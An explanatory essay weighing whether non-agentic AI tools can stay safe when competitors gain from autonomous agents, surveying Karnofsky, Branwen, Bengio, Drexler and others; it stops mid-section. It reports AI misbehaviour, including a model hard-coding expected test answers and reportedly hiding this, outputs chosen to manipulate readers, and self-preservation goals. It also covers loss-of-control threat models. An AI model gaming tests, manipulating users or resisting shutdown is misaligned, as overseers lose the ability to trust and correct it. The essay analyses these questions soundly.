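# Can non-agentic AI tools remain safe when competitors have incentives to build motivated agents?

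## What separates an AI tool from an AI agent

An AI tool gives people information or options, and they decide what to do and act. An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out itself, over many steps, to reach a goal. A navigation app that suggests a route is a tool, and a driverless taxi is an agent. Some researchers propose keeping the most capable AI as a tool that answers questions and makes predictions but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. They argue that a system without goals has no reason to deceive its owners or resist a shutdown. But other people can build agents, and may gain money, speed or military power by doing so. A developer who builds only tools might then lose out to them.

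### Compute and display, or compute and execute

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group trying to work out how to build a safe superhuman agent. His example of a tool, in a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. The software scores several routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and see another. The program gains nothing if the driver accepts its route, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

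Karnofsky then wrote the difference out as two short programs:

- **Tool:** (1) work out which action A gives the highest value of some parameter P, using a data set D; (2) summarise the result for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well.
- **Agent:** (1) do the same calculation; (2) execute A.

The distinction depends on whether a programmer can separate step 1 from step 2. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all existing software, so he predicted that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI. IBM's Watson, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky's tool also uses only the data it is given. If more data would improve the answer, the tool reports what it needs and why, and a person decides whether to collect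 it.

Displaying results instead of acting on them does not by itself make a system non-agentic, because reporting is also a kind of action. What a program displays changes what its reader does, and a capable enough program could choose its text for that effect. If a doctor asks for help with a patient, one program might look for the treatment that would work best if the doctor carried it out, and describe it. Another might look for the text that leads to the best result once the doctor has read it. The second program is an agent that acts through the doctor, and it may flatter, frighten or leave things out, because any of these could raise its score. The distinction between tool and agent therefore depends on whether the system selects its outputs for their accuracy as answers or for their effects on the world.

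Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had an older and deeper objection, which Karnofsky quotes. Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and which of countless possible answers to pick. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed to ordinary software, which does a good deal of searching without wanting anything. Yudkowsky's argument shows that powerful question-answering requires a lot of directed search, but it is less clear that such search requires a preference about anything outside the computer.

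### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems more finely in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The study guide *Superintelligence 15* goes through the relevant chapter, which has four types:

- An oracle only answers questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts in the world on its own, perhaps towards very distant objectives.
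- A tool is a system whose designers did not intend it to show goal-directed behaviour.

The types overlap. An oracle could be a tool that answers questions, like a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic, or it could be an agent whose only permitted action is answering. Karnofsky complained that his opponents always meant the second kind, an unfriendly mind locked in a box, whereas the non-agentic proposals concern the first. Bostrom also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. For example, a person can ask an oracle what a genie would do next, and then do it. The types therefore differ in how people keep control of a system, but they don't firmly limit what it can bring about.

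### Agency in degrees

Many real systems fall between tool and agent, and recent writers have mostly stopped drawing a single line between them. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, place each system along seven dimensions, including planning, learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room ranks modestly on these dimensions, and a motion-sensitive light switch ranks near zero. Such lists vary in length, but Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, observe that the prevailing definitions rely mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness.

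LawZero, the research organisation behind the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI, gives the shortest list of what makes an AI system an agent. According to its *Research* page, agency depends on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines affordances as the actions open to a system and its freedom in choosing among them, and intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

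A system is goal-directed if it prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns the probabilities in its data has no preferences, but its designer can give it one by making it count one class double. By this definition, a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually then make it somewhat goal-directed by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly.

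Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they worry about, and that removing any one of these would therefore prevent most ways of losing control. As a precaution, LawZero restricts both affordances and goal-directedness while keeping the intelligence.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions:

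- **Goal-directedness:** there are states that the system aims for in many situations and maintains against disturbance.
- **Autonomy:** the system starts its own behaviour, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer put in.
- **Efficacy:** its behaviour affects the world without anyone else's help.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and it has learned that some outcomes are useful only as steps to others.
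- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons that it can reflect on and revise.

Efficacy is the dimension closest to Karnofsky's second step, and Dung ties it to the human's role. It is absent if the system only presents information for a person to act on, low if the system acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and high if the system acts on the physical world without supervision. Dung does not add up the five scores. One system can be more agentic than another in planning but less so in autonomy, and there may be no answer to which is more agentic overall.

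Here is roughly where four familiar kinds of system fall.

| System | Power to act | Goals | Running without a person | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | None; the driver acts | Disputed | No | Long routes, by a fixed procedure |
| Protein-structure predictor | None; it outputs a structure | None beyond accuracy | No | None |
| Chatbot without tools | Text only | Some, from later training | No; it waits for a message | Writes plans but cannot carry them out |
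| Coding agent with internet access | Runs programs, edits files, contacts other computers | The task a user sets | Yes, once it has a task | Forms its own sub-goals and revises them |

The table has no column for intelligence because intelligence does not vary with the other properties. Programs such as AlphaFold predict protein structures better than any human expert, yet Chai and Railton note that people don't typically count AlphaFold as an agent, since it only predicts. The table also omits intentionality because Dung's examples of it are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals, and he allows at most that some present or near-future machines might meet part of its requirements.

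Sources disagree only mildly about whether a route planner has a goal. Karnofsky said that Google Maps has none. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a series of posts on the causal foundations of safe AI, call GPS navigation "somewhat goal-directed" but say it shows no drive to preserve itself. They test for a goal by whether behaviour adapts when circumstances change. For example, a man who waters his lawn to keep it green will water less if someone plants a grass that needs less water. A route planner that finds a way round a closed road passes a weak version of this test and is still harmless.

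The disagreement is greater over language models. Dung thinks a large model trained on text has a goal, accurate text prediction, because describing it that way helps people predict its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues require a preference about the state of the environment, which they don't find in a pure text predictor. Their narrower definition is more useful for safety questions because a system can be extremely good at prediction and still have no goal of changing anything beyond its own output.

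"Text only" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a language model that talks to millions of people has far more influence than one that talks only to its developers. The chatbot and the coding agent in the table may also contain the same model. The difference between them is a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to programs and the internet.

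### What "motivated" adds

A coding agent that fixes a bug pursues a goal that someone else gave it, and the goal ends once the bug is fixed. Chai and Railton write that for now people mostly specify the end goals of such systems, which can only form sub-goals and carry out plans. A motivated agent, by contrast, has goals that persist from one situation to the next and guide its choices in each, whether or not its makers built them in.

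*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) offers two relevant measures, goal persistence and preference rigidity. Goal persistence is how doggedly a system pursues its goal when its first approaches fail. Preference rigidity is how far it keeps the same preferences across tasks, regardless of what each task requires. High rigidity makes an agent motivated. An agent can have high persistence and low rigidity, in which case it will try forty ways of making a test pass and then start the next task without carrying over any preferences from the last.

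Such goals may not be the ones the system's developers intended. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for the results of its actions, but as *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes, the trained agent may not adopt the reward function as its goal. An agent with a lasting goal also tends to develop the goal of preserving itself. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent cannot pursue anything once it stops existing, and they think this is probably why humans want to preserve their own agency.

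Describing an AI system as an agent does not require attributing feelings or an inner life to it, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explicitly avoids assuming humanlike mental states. Some critics think even this limited description claims too much. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, find no agreed definition of "agent" in the literature and note that some formal definitions include thermostats and possibly soap bubbles. They regard much of what companies sell as "agentic AI" as a facade over pattern completion, and cite critics who argue that these systems have no goals independent of their prompts. If those critics are right, that is mildly reassuring about motivation, since the goals would disappear with the prompt. It is not reassuring about agency, because a program that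 only imitates the pursuit of a goal can still break into a server.

Competitors may not want *motivated* agents as such. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* attributes the rise of agentic capabilities partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. A customer who wants a task done has no use for a machine with its own preferences, but will pay more for an agent that doesn't give up at the first error. Developers therefore have a reason to train for persistence, and this training may produce lasting goals as an unwanted by-product.

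### Three meanings of "remain safe"

Whether tools can "remain safe" is really three questions, and a tool could pass on one and fail on another.

An AI tool can cause harm without any agency. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects examples. A summary may leave out the one drawback that people would care about, and users check less as their trust grows. Traffic can get worse for everyone when thousands of drivers each follow an app's best route. Accurate answers can also help people do harm, and Bengio and colleagues mention bioweapon design and tailored propaganda. Branwen also cites Bostrom's idea that an oracle might simplify or control the world to make questions about it easier to answer, which applies to the boxed-agent kind of oracle, whose outputs serve a goal.

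Bengio and colleagues describe how users could turn even the non-agentic design they propose into an agent. A user writes a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out each answer, and feeds the results back in as new observations. The predictor is unchanged, but the program and the predictor together are an agent. A system that requires a person to approve each step can also become an agent in practice if that person starts approving everything without reading it.

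Even a perfectly safe tool in one laboratory does not prevent an agent in another from causing harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single superintelligent agent could do immense damage even if friendly systems of similar ability existed, because some attacks are much faster than the defences against them. Their example is an engineered virus, which could spread for months while people test and manufacture a vaccine.

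Competition affects the first question least. A rival's driverless taxis don't make a route planner's directions any worse, although a hurried developer may test them less. Competition affects the second question more, because users have rivals of their own. A firm whose staff approve every step competes with firms whose staff don't, and the company that made the tool has little control over which approach its customers choose. The third question depends almost entirely on what other people have reason to build.

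Karnofsky had already addressed a version of this worry in 2012. People told him that some teams would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace everyone else. He answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Singularity Institute's theory of friendly agents, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good reply to the Institute, but by making it he concedes that safe tools are not enough to make the world safe, and that somebody also has to restrain the people who want agents.

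There are five main views on whether AI can stay restricted to tools. Branwen argues that agents will displace tools because they will be more useful and more intelligent. Others, in line with Karnofsky's forecast, expect tools to remain competitive without a ban on agents. LawZero hopes that non-agentic AI can serve as a guardrail, checking the actions that other people's agents propose and blocking those that are too dangerous. A fourth view is that tools keep the world safe only if governments ban the dangerous kinds of agent. The fifth is that agents are coming regardless, so careful developers should build them first.

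## The view that agents will displace tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool-only rule cannot last because agents will beat tools both at getting things done and at thinking. He doesn't claim that agents are safe, only that people will choose them anyway. His argument has four premises:

1. People want results, and a tool gives them only advice.
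2. A person has to approve and carry out that advice, and the faster the tool gets, the more that person holds everything up.
3. A system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments also becomes better at prediction than one that cannot.
4. Markets and wars punish whoever uses the weaker system, and some people will choose agents whatever the rest decide.

The engineer Eric Drexler looked at much the same trends and forecast the opposite, that narrow tools would win economically.

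### Approval as the slowest step

Most people who ask for driving directions want to reach a destination, preferably without driving. Advice can also expire before anyone can act on it, as with a stock tip that is good for only a few microseconds. Chai and Railton make the same point about driverless taxis, which would be useless if passengers had to specify every action, and which sometimes have to avoid a crash before there is time to consult a human.

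Branwen explains the cost of human approval with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. It states that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If review takes a fraction r of the original time, and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r)/k).

If a 100-hour job consists of 80 hours of work and 20 hours of review, an AI that does the work ten times faster cuts the work to 8 hours and the whole job to 28, making the job about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 hours of review, so the job could never run more than 5 times faster. A firm could cut the job to 10 hours (10 times faster) by also automating the review at the same tenfold speed, or to 8 hours (12.5 times faster) by dropping the review.

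The gain from dropping review grows as the AI improves:

| Speed of the AI at the work | Hours with human review | Hours without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times human speed | 60 | 40 | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 28 | 8 | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 0.8 | 26 times |

The better a firm's AI, the more speed the firm gives up by keeping human reviewers, from a little with a mediocre AI to most of the possible speed with an excellent one. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions. Trading firms therefore keep few people in the loop, and when something goes wrong those people may not understand the problem until the losses are large.

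Human reviewers can also stop improving a program's decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

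Competition can change what a system aims at as well as what it is allowed to do. YouTube's recommender used to predict which video a user would watch next. Its engineers then moved to reinforcement learning, which accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. The work's lead author said in 2019 that it was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the system could "lead the users toward a different state". The recommender still only displays videos for viewers to click, but it now selects them for their effect on the viewer, which makes it an agent in the sense that matters for safety.

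The main objection to this half of the argument is that Amdahl's law applies to every slow step, not just human approval. Suppose an AI proposes a drug, a chemist spends a week reviewing the proposal, and clinical trials then take years. Removing the chemist saves only a week. Human approval takes up a large share of the total time when the other steps are fast, as in trading, driving or computer attacks, but a small share when the work has to wait for laboratories, construction or courts. Employers can also shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers or having them check only the risky steps.

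Branwen partly answers this by pointing out that the US Air Force found it very hard to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading the pilots it had to approve decisions without really checking them. Checking only the risky steps is also a move towards agents, since the system takes the other steps by itself. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. This half of the argument therefore supports the claim that there will be a lasting temptation to drop human approval, but not that everyone will give in to it.

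*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the idea of a human bottleneck to a whole economy. In its "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In its "Agent World", AI can replace them, and people can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, growth averages 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, and Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large on average. A minority of runs with explosive growth raises that average. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years.

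Sytsma calls the direction of this result unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as limited by the growth of the human population. The result therefore shows how much Branwen's premise would matter if true, but isn't independent evidence for it. What agents actually gained for their users in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence. The model's results on partial adoption are more informative. Growth barely improves when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when they make up 90% or more, annual growth exceeds Tool World's by more than 25 percentage points by 2045. If that is right, most of the gain goes to whoever removes people from research almost entirely, and those who keep a cautious mixture of humans and agents get little of it.

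### How acting improves thinking

Branwen's less familiar argument is that tools would do worse than agents even at answering questions. Karnofsky's tool works from the data it is given, and a person decides whether to collect more. Branwen thinks much of what makes learning efficient is choosing what to look at next, which this tool leaves to a person.

The clearest example is active learning, in which a system picks the examples that it wants people to label. Suppose a chemical is poisonous above some unknown dose, and a learner has to find this dose to within one part in a thousand. If someone tests doses at random, the learner needs on the order of a thousand results. If the learner picks the doses, it can test the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, to reach an error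 of ε the learner needs about 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Choosing examples still helps when a problem doesn't divide so neatly, as most real problems don't. An image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog" every time, and another random batch of mostly dogs will not help it much, so it needs to be able to request photos of cats.

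Branwen's other main example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games, which is a job for a tool. By Branwen's account, this made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, with a reward for winning, and became superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. A program that only imitates people doesn't learn to handle situations they avoid. For example, a Go program trained only on human games can fail badly when an opponent tries a line of play so bad that no human in the database used it. AlphaZero, a successor, used no human games. Chai and Railton report that its developers argued it played better the more human input they removed.

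Branwen also counts choices made inside the program as actions. Attention mechanisms select which parts of an input to devote computation to, and other methods determine how long to keep computing, how fast to learn or how to design the network itself. Each of these actions tends to improve the results.

But this use of the word "action" covers much more than a tool-only rule would forbid. A network can give more weight to one word than another without changing anything outside the computer or having any preference about the world. AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board, and the finished program could show a human player the best moves with a score beside each, as Karnofsky wanted Watson to do. So developers can use an agent's learning methods to produce a program that people use as a tool.

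One good reply is that Go has a perfect simulator, while companies, wars and most of biology do not, so a system that learns about them by experiment has to experiment on the real thing. A person could approve each experiment, but this brings back the delay from Amdahl's law. Another good reply is that reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to leave a system with goals of its own, and developers already use it to get better answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes how "reasoning models" learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before they reply. Branwen's prediction that good question-answering would come to rely on this kind of training has held up well. His stronger claim, that the best answers must come from a system with the power to act in the world, is still unproven.

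### The superset argument

Branwen also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to give an answer, as a tool would, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and better when acting helps. Formally, a tool's possible behaviors are a subset of an agent's, so the best score an agent can achieve is at least as high as the best a tool can.

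The logic is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Developers get only the systems their training finds, and a larger set of possible systems takes longer to search. Branwen acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration. He also concedes that more flexible systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. A tool may well perform better on a fixed budget, though Branwen expects agents to do increasingly well relative to tools as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

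The proof also leaves out accidents. Counting them in the score would not, in theory, make the tool the better choice, since the ideal agent would then avoid harmful actions too. But nobody can be sure they have the ideal agent. In testing, an agent that has learned to avoid harmful actions looks the same as one that hasn't yet met the situation in which it would take them. A system with no means of acting doesn't have to learn to avoid them.

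Suppose a tool earns its owner 100 a year and an agent earns 125, but the agent may cause an accident that costs 5,000. The agent is the better choice on average only if the chance of an accident is below 0.5% a year (25 divided by 5,000). If the owner pays only a tenth of the damage and others bear the rest, the agent is the more profitable choice for the owner as long as that chance is below 5%. A firm can therefore profit by choosing an agent that leaves the world worse off. Researchers use game-theoretic models of technology races to study what happens when several firms face this choice at once.

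Sytsma also leaves out accidents, by assuming that Agent World has solved its safety problems. Sytsma then estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the growth lost through 2045, depending on how strongly the decision-maker dislikes risk. Sytsma notes that this is a low bar if the alternative includes a chance of human extinction. A planner who cared about everyone could sensibly choose tools based on these simulations, but a firm that kept the profits from agents while others shared the risk would not.

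### A tool's best plan

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason to expect tools to turn into agents. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else the owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal," and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The plan could also be less explicit, such as copying the software into an agent or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

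A reader objected in the comments that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that the instruction to stop applies to the tool's own computation, so the tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop as instructed. The reader answered that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

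Armstrong is right on the narrow point about stopping, but Google Maps is a fair example, because a route planner searches only over routes. The danger arises when the search covers every kind of plan, including plans about the AI. Armstrong said only that he could set up a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become an agent. He said that working out how far this applies to the real world was a much longer project.

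The word "want" in Armstrong's title is also misleading. He suggests that the tool might hide its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, but a non-agentic tool has no such preferences and would simply give honest advice. If using the AI as an agent is the best way to reach the goal, an accurate tool will report this, and its owner is free to refuse. The owner's rivals then make refusing difficult, so Armstrong's argument becomes a version of Branwen's economic one.

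### Long tasks and goal pursuit

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), argues that an AI with the skills people most want will also pursue goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it despite obstacles, and he makes no claim about feelings. Long projects bring too many surprises to plan fully in advance, so a system that finishes them must notice each obstacle, get round it and return to the target, which is wanting in Soares's sense. He adds that the target may not be the one its developers trained for, and that people who try to shut the system down are another obstacle.

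The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later restated the point in a review of the post. He wrote that language models don't try very hard to reach distant goals, which relieves people who worry about AI but disappoints investors who want an AI that can found and run a company. If developers build what the investors want, the people who worry about AI lose their reason for relief.

The best objection is that Soares's definition is too weak to support the conclusion. A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around every obstacle to X, and if it is then asked for Y, it will do the same for Y. It is persistent without having rigid preferences, and the user still controls the target. Similarly, a company can pursue a ten-year goal even though most of its staff are only trying to please their managers this week. Developers might train an AI in the same way, by having people rate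 each hour's work on how sensible it looks and never rewarding the system for the distant outcome.

Soares's defenders can reply that developers have strong reasons to reward outcomes instead, since hourly ratings are slow and may limit performance. Byrnes considers step-by-step supervision sound in principle but is sceptical that it will work in practice. He also lists the simpler option of keeping people in the loop, despite the economic pressure, and not building AI that completes long projects by itself. Soares's argument is therefore compatible with safe tools, but it implies that people who stick to tools give up the ability to delegate a long project without supervising it.

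Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that this is already happening and that AI systems get more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Their best example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made software pass its tests by writing in the expected answers. Some users reported that it also hid the cheating in other files. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but training had rewarded passing tests. The example shows more than persistence, because the habit carries over from one task to the next against users' wishes, but it doesn't show a lasting goal about the world outside the task.

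Measurements give the claim mixed support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that traits such as persistence and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. In its preliminary results, scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. That fits Soares's picture of getting round obstacles. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates trying from ability by using a model's results on subtasks to estimate how well it could do on the whole task. Goal-directedness in this sense was fairly consistent across tasks, like a stable trait, but it differed from task performance, since a model can be skilled without using all its skill.

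Hägele and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against Soares. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, which comes from making the same mistake every time, as a model with a wrong goal would, and variance, which comes from answers scattering at random. Incoherence, defined as variance divided by total error, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a fixed target. Larger models learned what the target was faster than they learned to keep heading for it. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI's failures to look more like industrial accidents than scheming.

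Critics think this goes too far. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" here isn't what people normally mean by the word. Because it is variance divided by total error, it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example, if total error falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 5 to 1.5, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the model's answers vary less. Questions that need more reasoning are also usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question and found the same pattern, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* still holds that the experiments don't settle the conclusion.

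Hägele and colleagues also limit their claim. They believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, and they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, most errors would come from consistent pursuit of it as models improve. Incoherence is also unlikely to last if developers can remove it, because customers who pay for persistence will also pay for consistent behavior.

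## The view that tools can compete without a ban

Karnofsky thought developers would build tools even without a rule against agents. In his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he pointed out that ordinary software kept surpassing people in new fields while still running as a tool. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to score its options before it acts on one. If so, programmers could leave out the action step in advanced AI as well.

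Karnofsky also noticed that programmers rarely separate a program's intelligence from its helpfulness. His impression was that Watson's engineers could judge it only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. A program that cleverly pursued the wrong thing would have looked to them like a bad program, and so would have been hard to sell.

Karnofsky did expect tools to gain some freedom. People might let a tool collect more of its own data, and stop reviewing each step once it had proved reliable. These are sensible engineering decisions, but enough of them turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky has since become much more worried about AI, and by 2022 he was arguing that ordinary training methods could give AI systems unintended aims. Others have made the economic case for tools more fully than he did.

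### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler thought researchers had borrowed their picture of superintelligence, a single mind pursuing a goal, from idealised models of human decision-makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he looked instead at how developers produce AI systems and what customers use them for. He called the resulting picture Comprehensive AI Services.

In this view, developers supply services that perform tasks for customers. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service, for instance, takes one document, uses a few seconds of computing, returns one translation and stops. Customers combine services to do larger jobs. With enough services, the collection can do what people expect of a general intelligence, although no single service can.

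Developing AI also consists of tasks, such as collecting data, training a model and testing it, so services can do these too. Better development services then produce better services of every kind, including the next development services. Progress could become very fast without any program rewriting itself. Shah's (2019) summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* describes an intelligence explosion that happens before anyone has built a single all-purpose agent. Customers in this world can still buy agents. Drexler, quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress depends on them.

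Suppose a company wants a drug for a kidney disease. It might buy five services, with limits like these:

| Service | Task | Budget | Stops when it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target finder | Rank proteins that may drive the disease | Two days of computing | A list of 20 proteins |
| Molecule designer | Propose molecules that bind to one chosen protein | A week of computing | 500 candidates |
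| Toxicity predictor | Estimate how harmful each candidate is | A few hours of computing | A score for each candidate |
| Laboratory robot | Make and test the best candidates | A month and a fixed stock of chemicals | 30 sets of results |
| Trial designer | Draft a plan for testing the drug on patients | A day of computing | One draft for doctors and the regulator |

Staff read each result and decide whether to order the next service. The company aims to get a drug approved, but none of the five programs gains anything if the drug succeeds. If the toxicity predictor keeps missing liver damage, the company orders one development service to gather more test results, another to train a new predictor, and a third to compare the new predictor with the old one on molecules that neither was trained on. The work stops when the new version passes.

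This arrangement could compete well. The company can buy each service from whoever makes the best one, test it against a narrow specification and replace it without changing the others. Human approval also adds little delay here, since five decisions of two days each are short compared with years of clinical trials.

But developers now train one large general model and adapt it to thousands of jobs, whereas many readers took Drexler to be describing a separate model trained from scratch for each task. In his later *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler still recommends thinking about advanced AI as compositions of systems. His limits also apply to a general model, because ordinary software can give it one task, a budget and an end point. The company loses some of its protection, though, because if the same model designs the molecules and predicts their toxicity, it may miss the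 same danger twice.

The company could also replace its project managers with a program that orders each service and decides what to do next. Together, the program and the services would be an agent that pursues a goal for years. Drexler's model allows this because it makes agency optional, but he claims that nobody needs such a program to get the benefits of advanced AI.

That is plausible for the drug company, which would save ten days. It is less plausible for someone who wants an unsupervised program to make as much money as it can by any means it finds. Bounded services can meet all the needs of a productive business without giving that customer what they want.

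### Control as good business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is likely to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They think most of AI's benefits and harms come when people put it to use, so companies, courts and regulators have years to decide how it should be used.

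Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of programs that predict how individual people will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis made by the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis.

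They also compare AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which have needed more than twenty years of a similar process because they can't learn by crashing repeatedly. This limits Branwen's argument that acting improves thinking, since where mistakes have serious consequences, an agent can learn from its actions only as fast as people allow it to act.

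*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show they will stay gradual or resemble those of earlier technologies. Slow adoption also doesn't imply a preference for tools, since a hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may then adopt an agent.

The second half of the case is that companies will have a business reason to keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end, but think the added risk will deter most of them.

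However, they consider human approval of every step an extreme form of control. In most settings, they say, it turns into a rubber stamp or is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". So they agree with Branwen that rivals will drop human approval, but they would replace it with other controls. For example, an AI system that pays a company's bills might be allowed to pay known suppliers up to $1,000 each, with no access to salaries and an automatic stop after ten payments in an hour. People would audit its records and could reverse its payments. The system would still be an agent, but its owner would have limited in advance how much damage it could do.

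Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of careful companies winning also involves agents, in this case self-driving cars. Waymo, which sells rides in driverless taxis, had a reputation for caution and the best safety results among the developers. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. Since all three companies were developing agents, the example supports the claim that competition can reward safety, but not the claim that it rewards tools.

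### Licences, lawsuits and insurance

Cruise's fall also depended on an official's power to revoke a licence, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. They add that aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly supervises medical devices that contain AI. In such fields, developers must provide evidence that a product is safe before they can sell it, which is easier for a system that does one thing.

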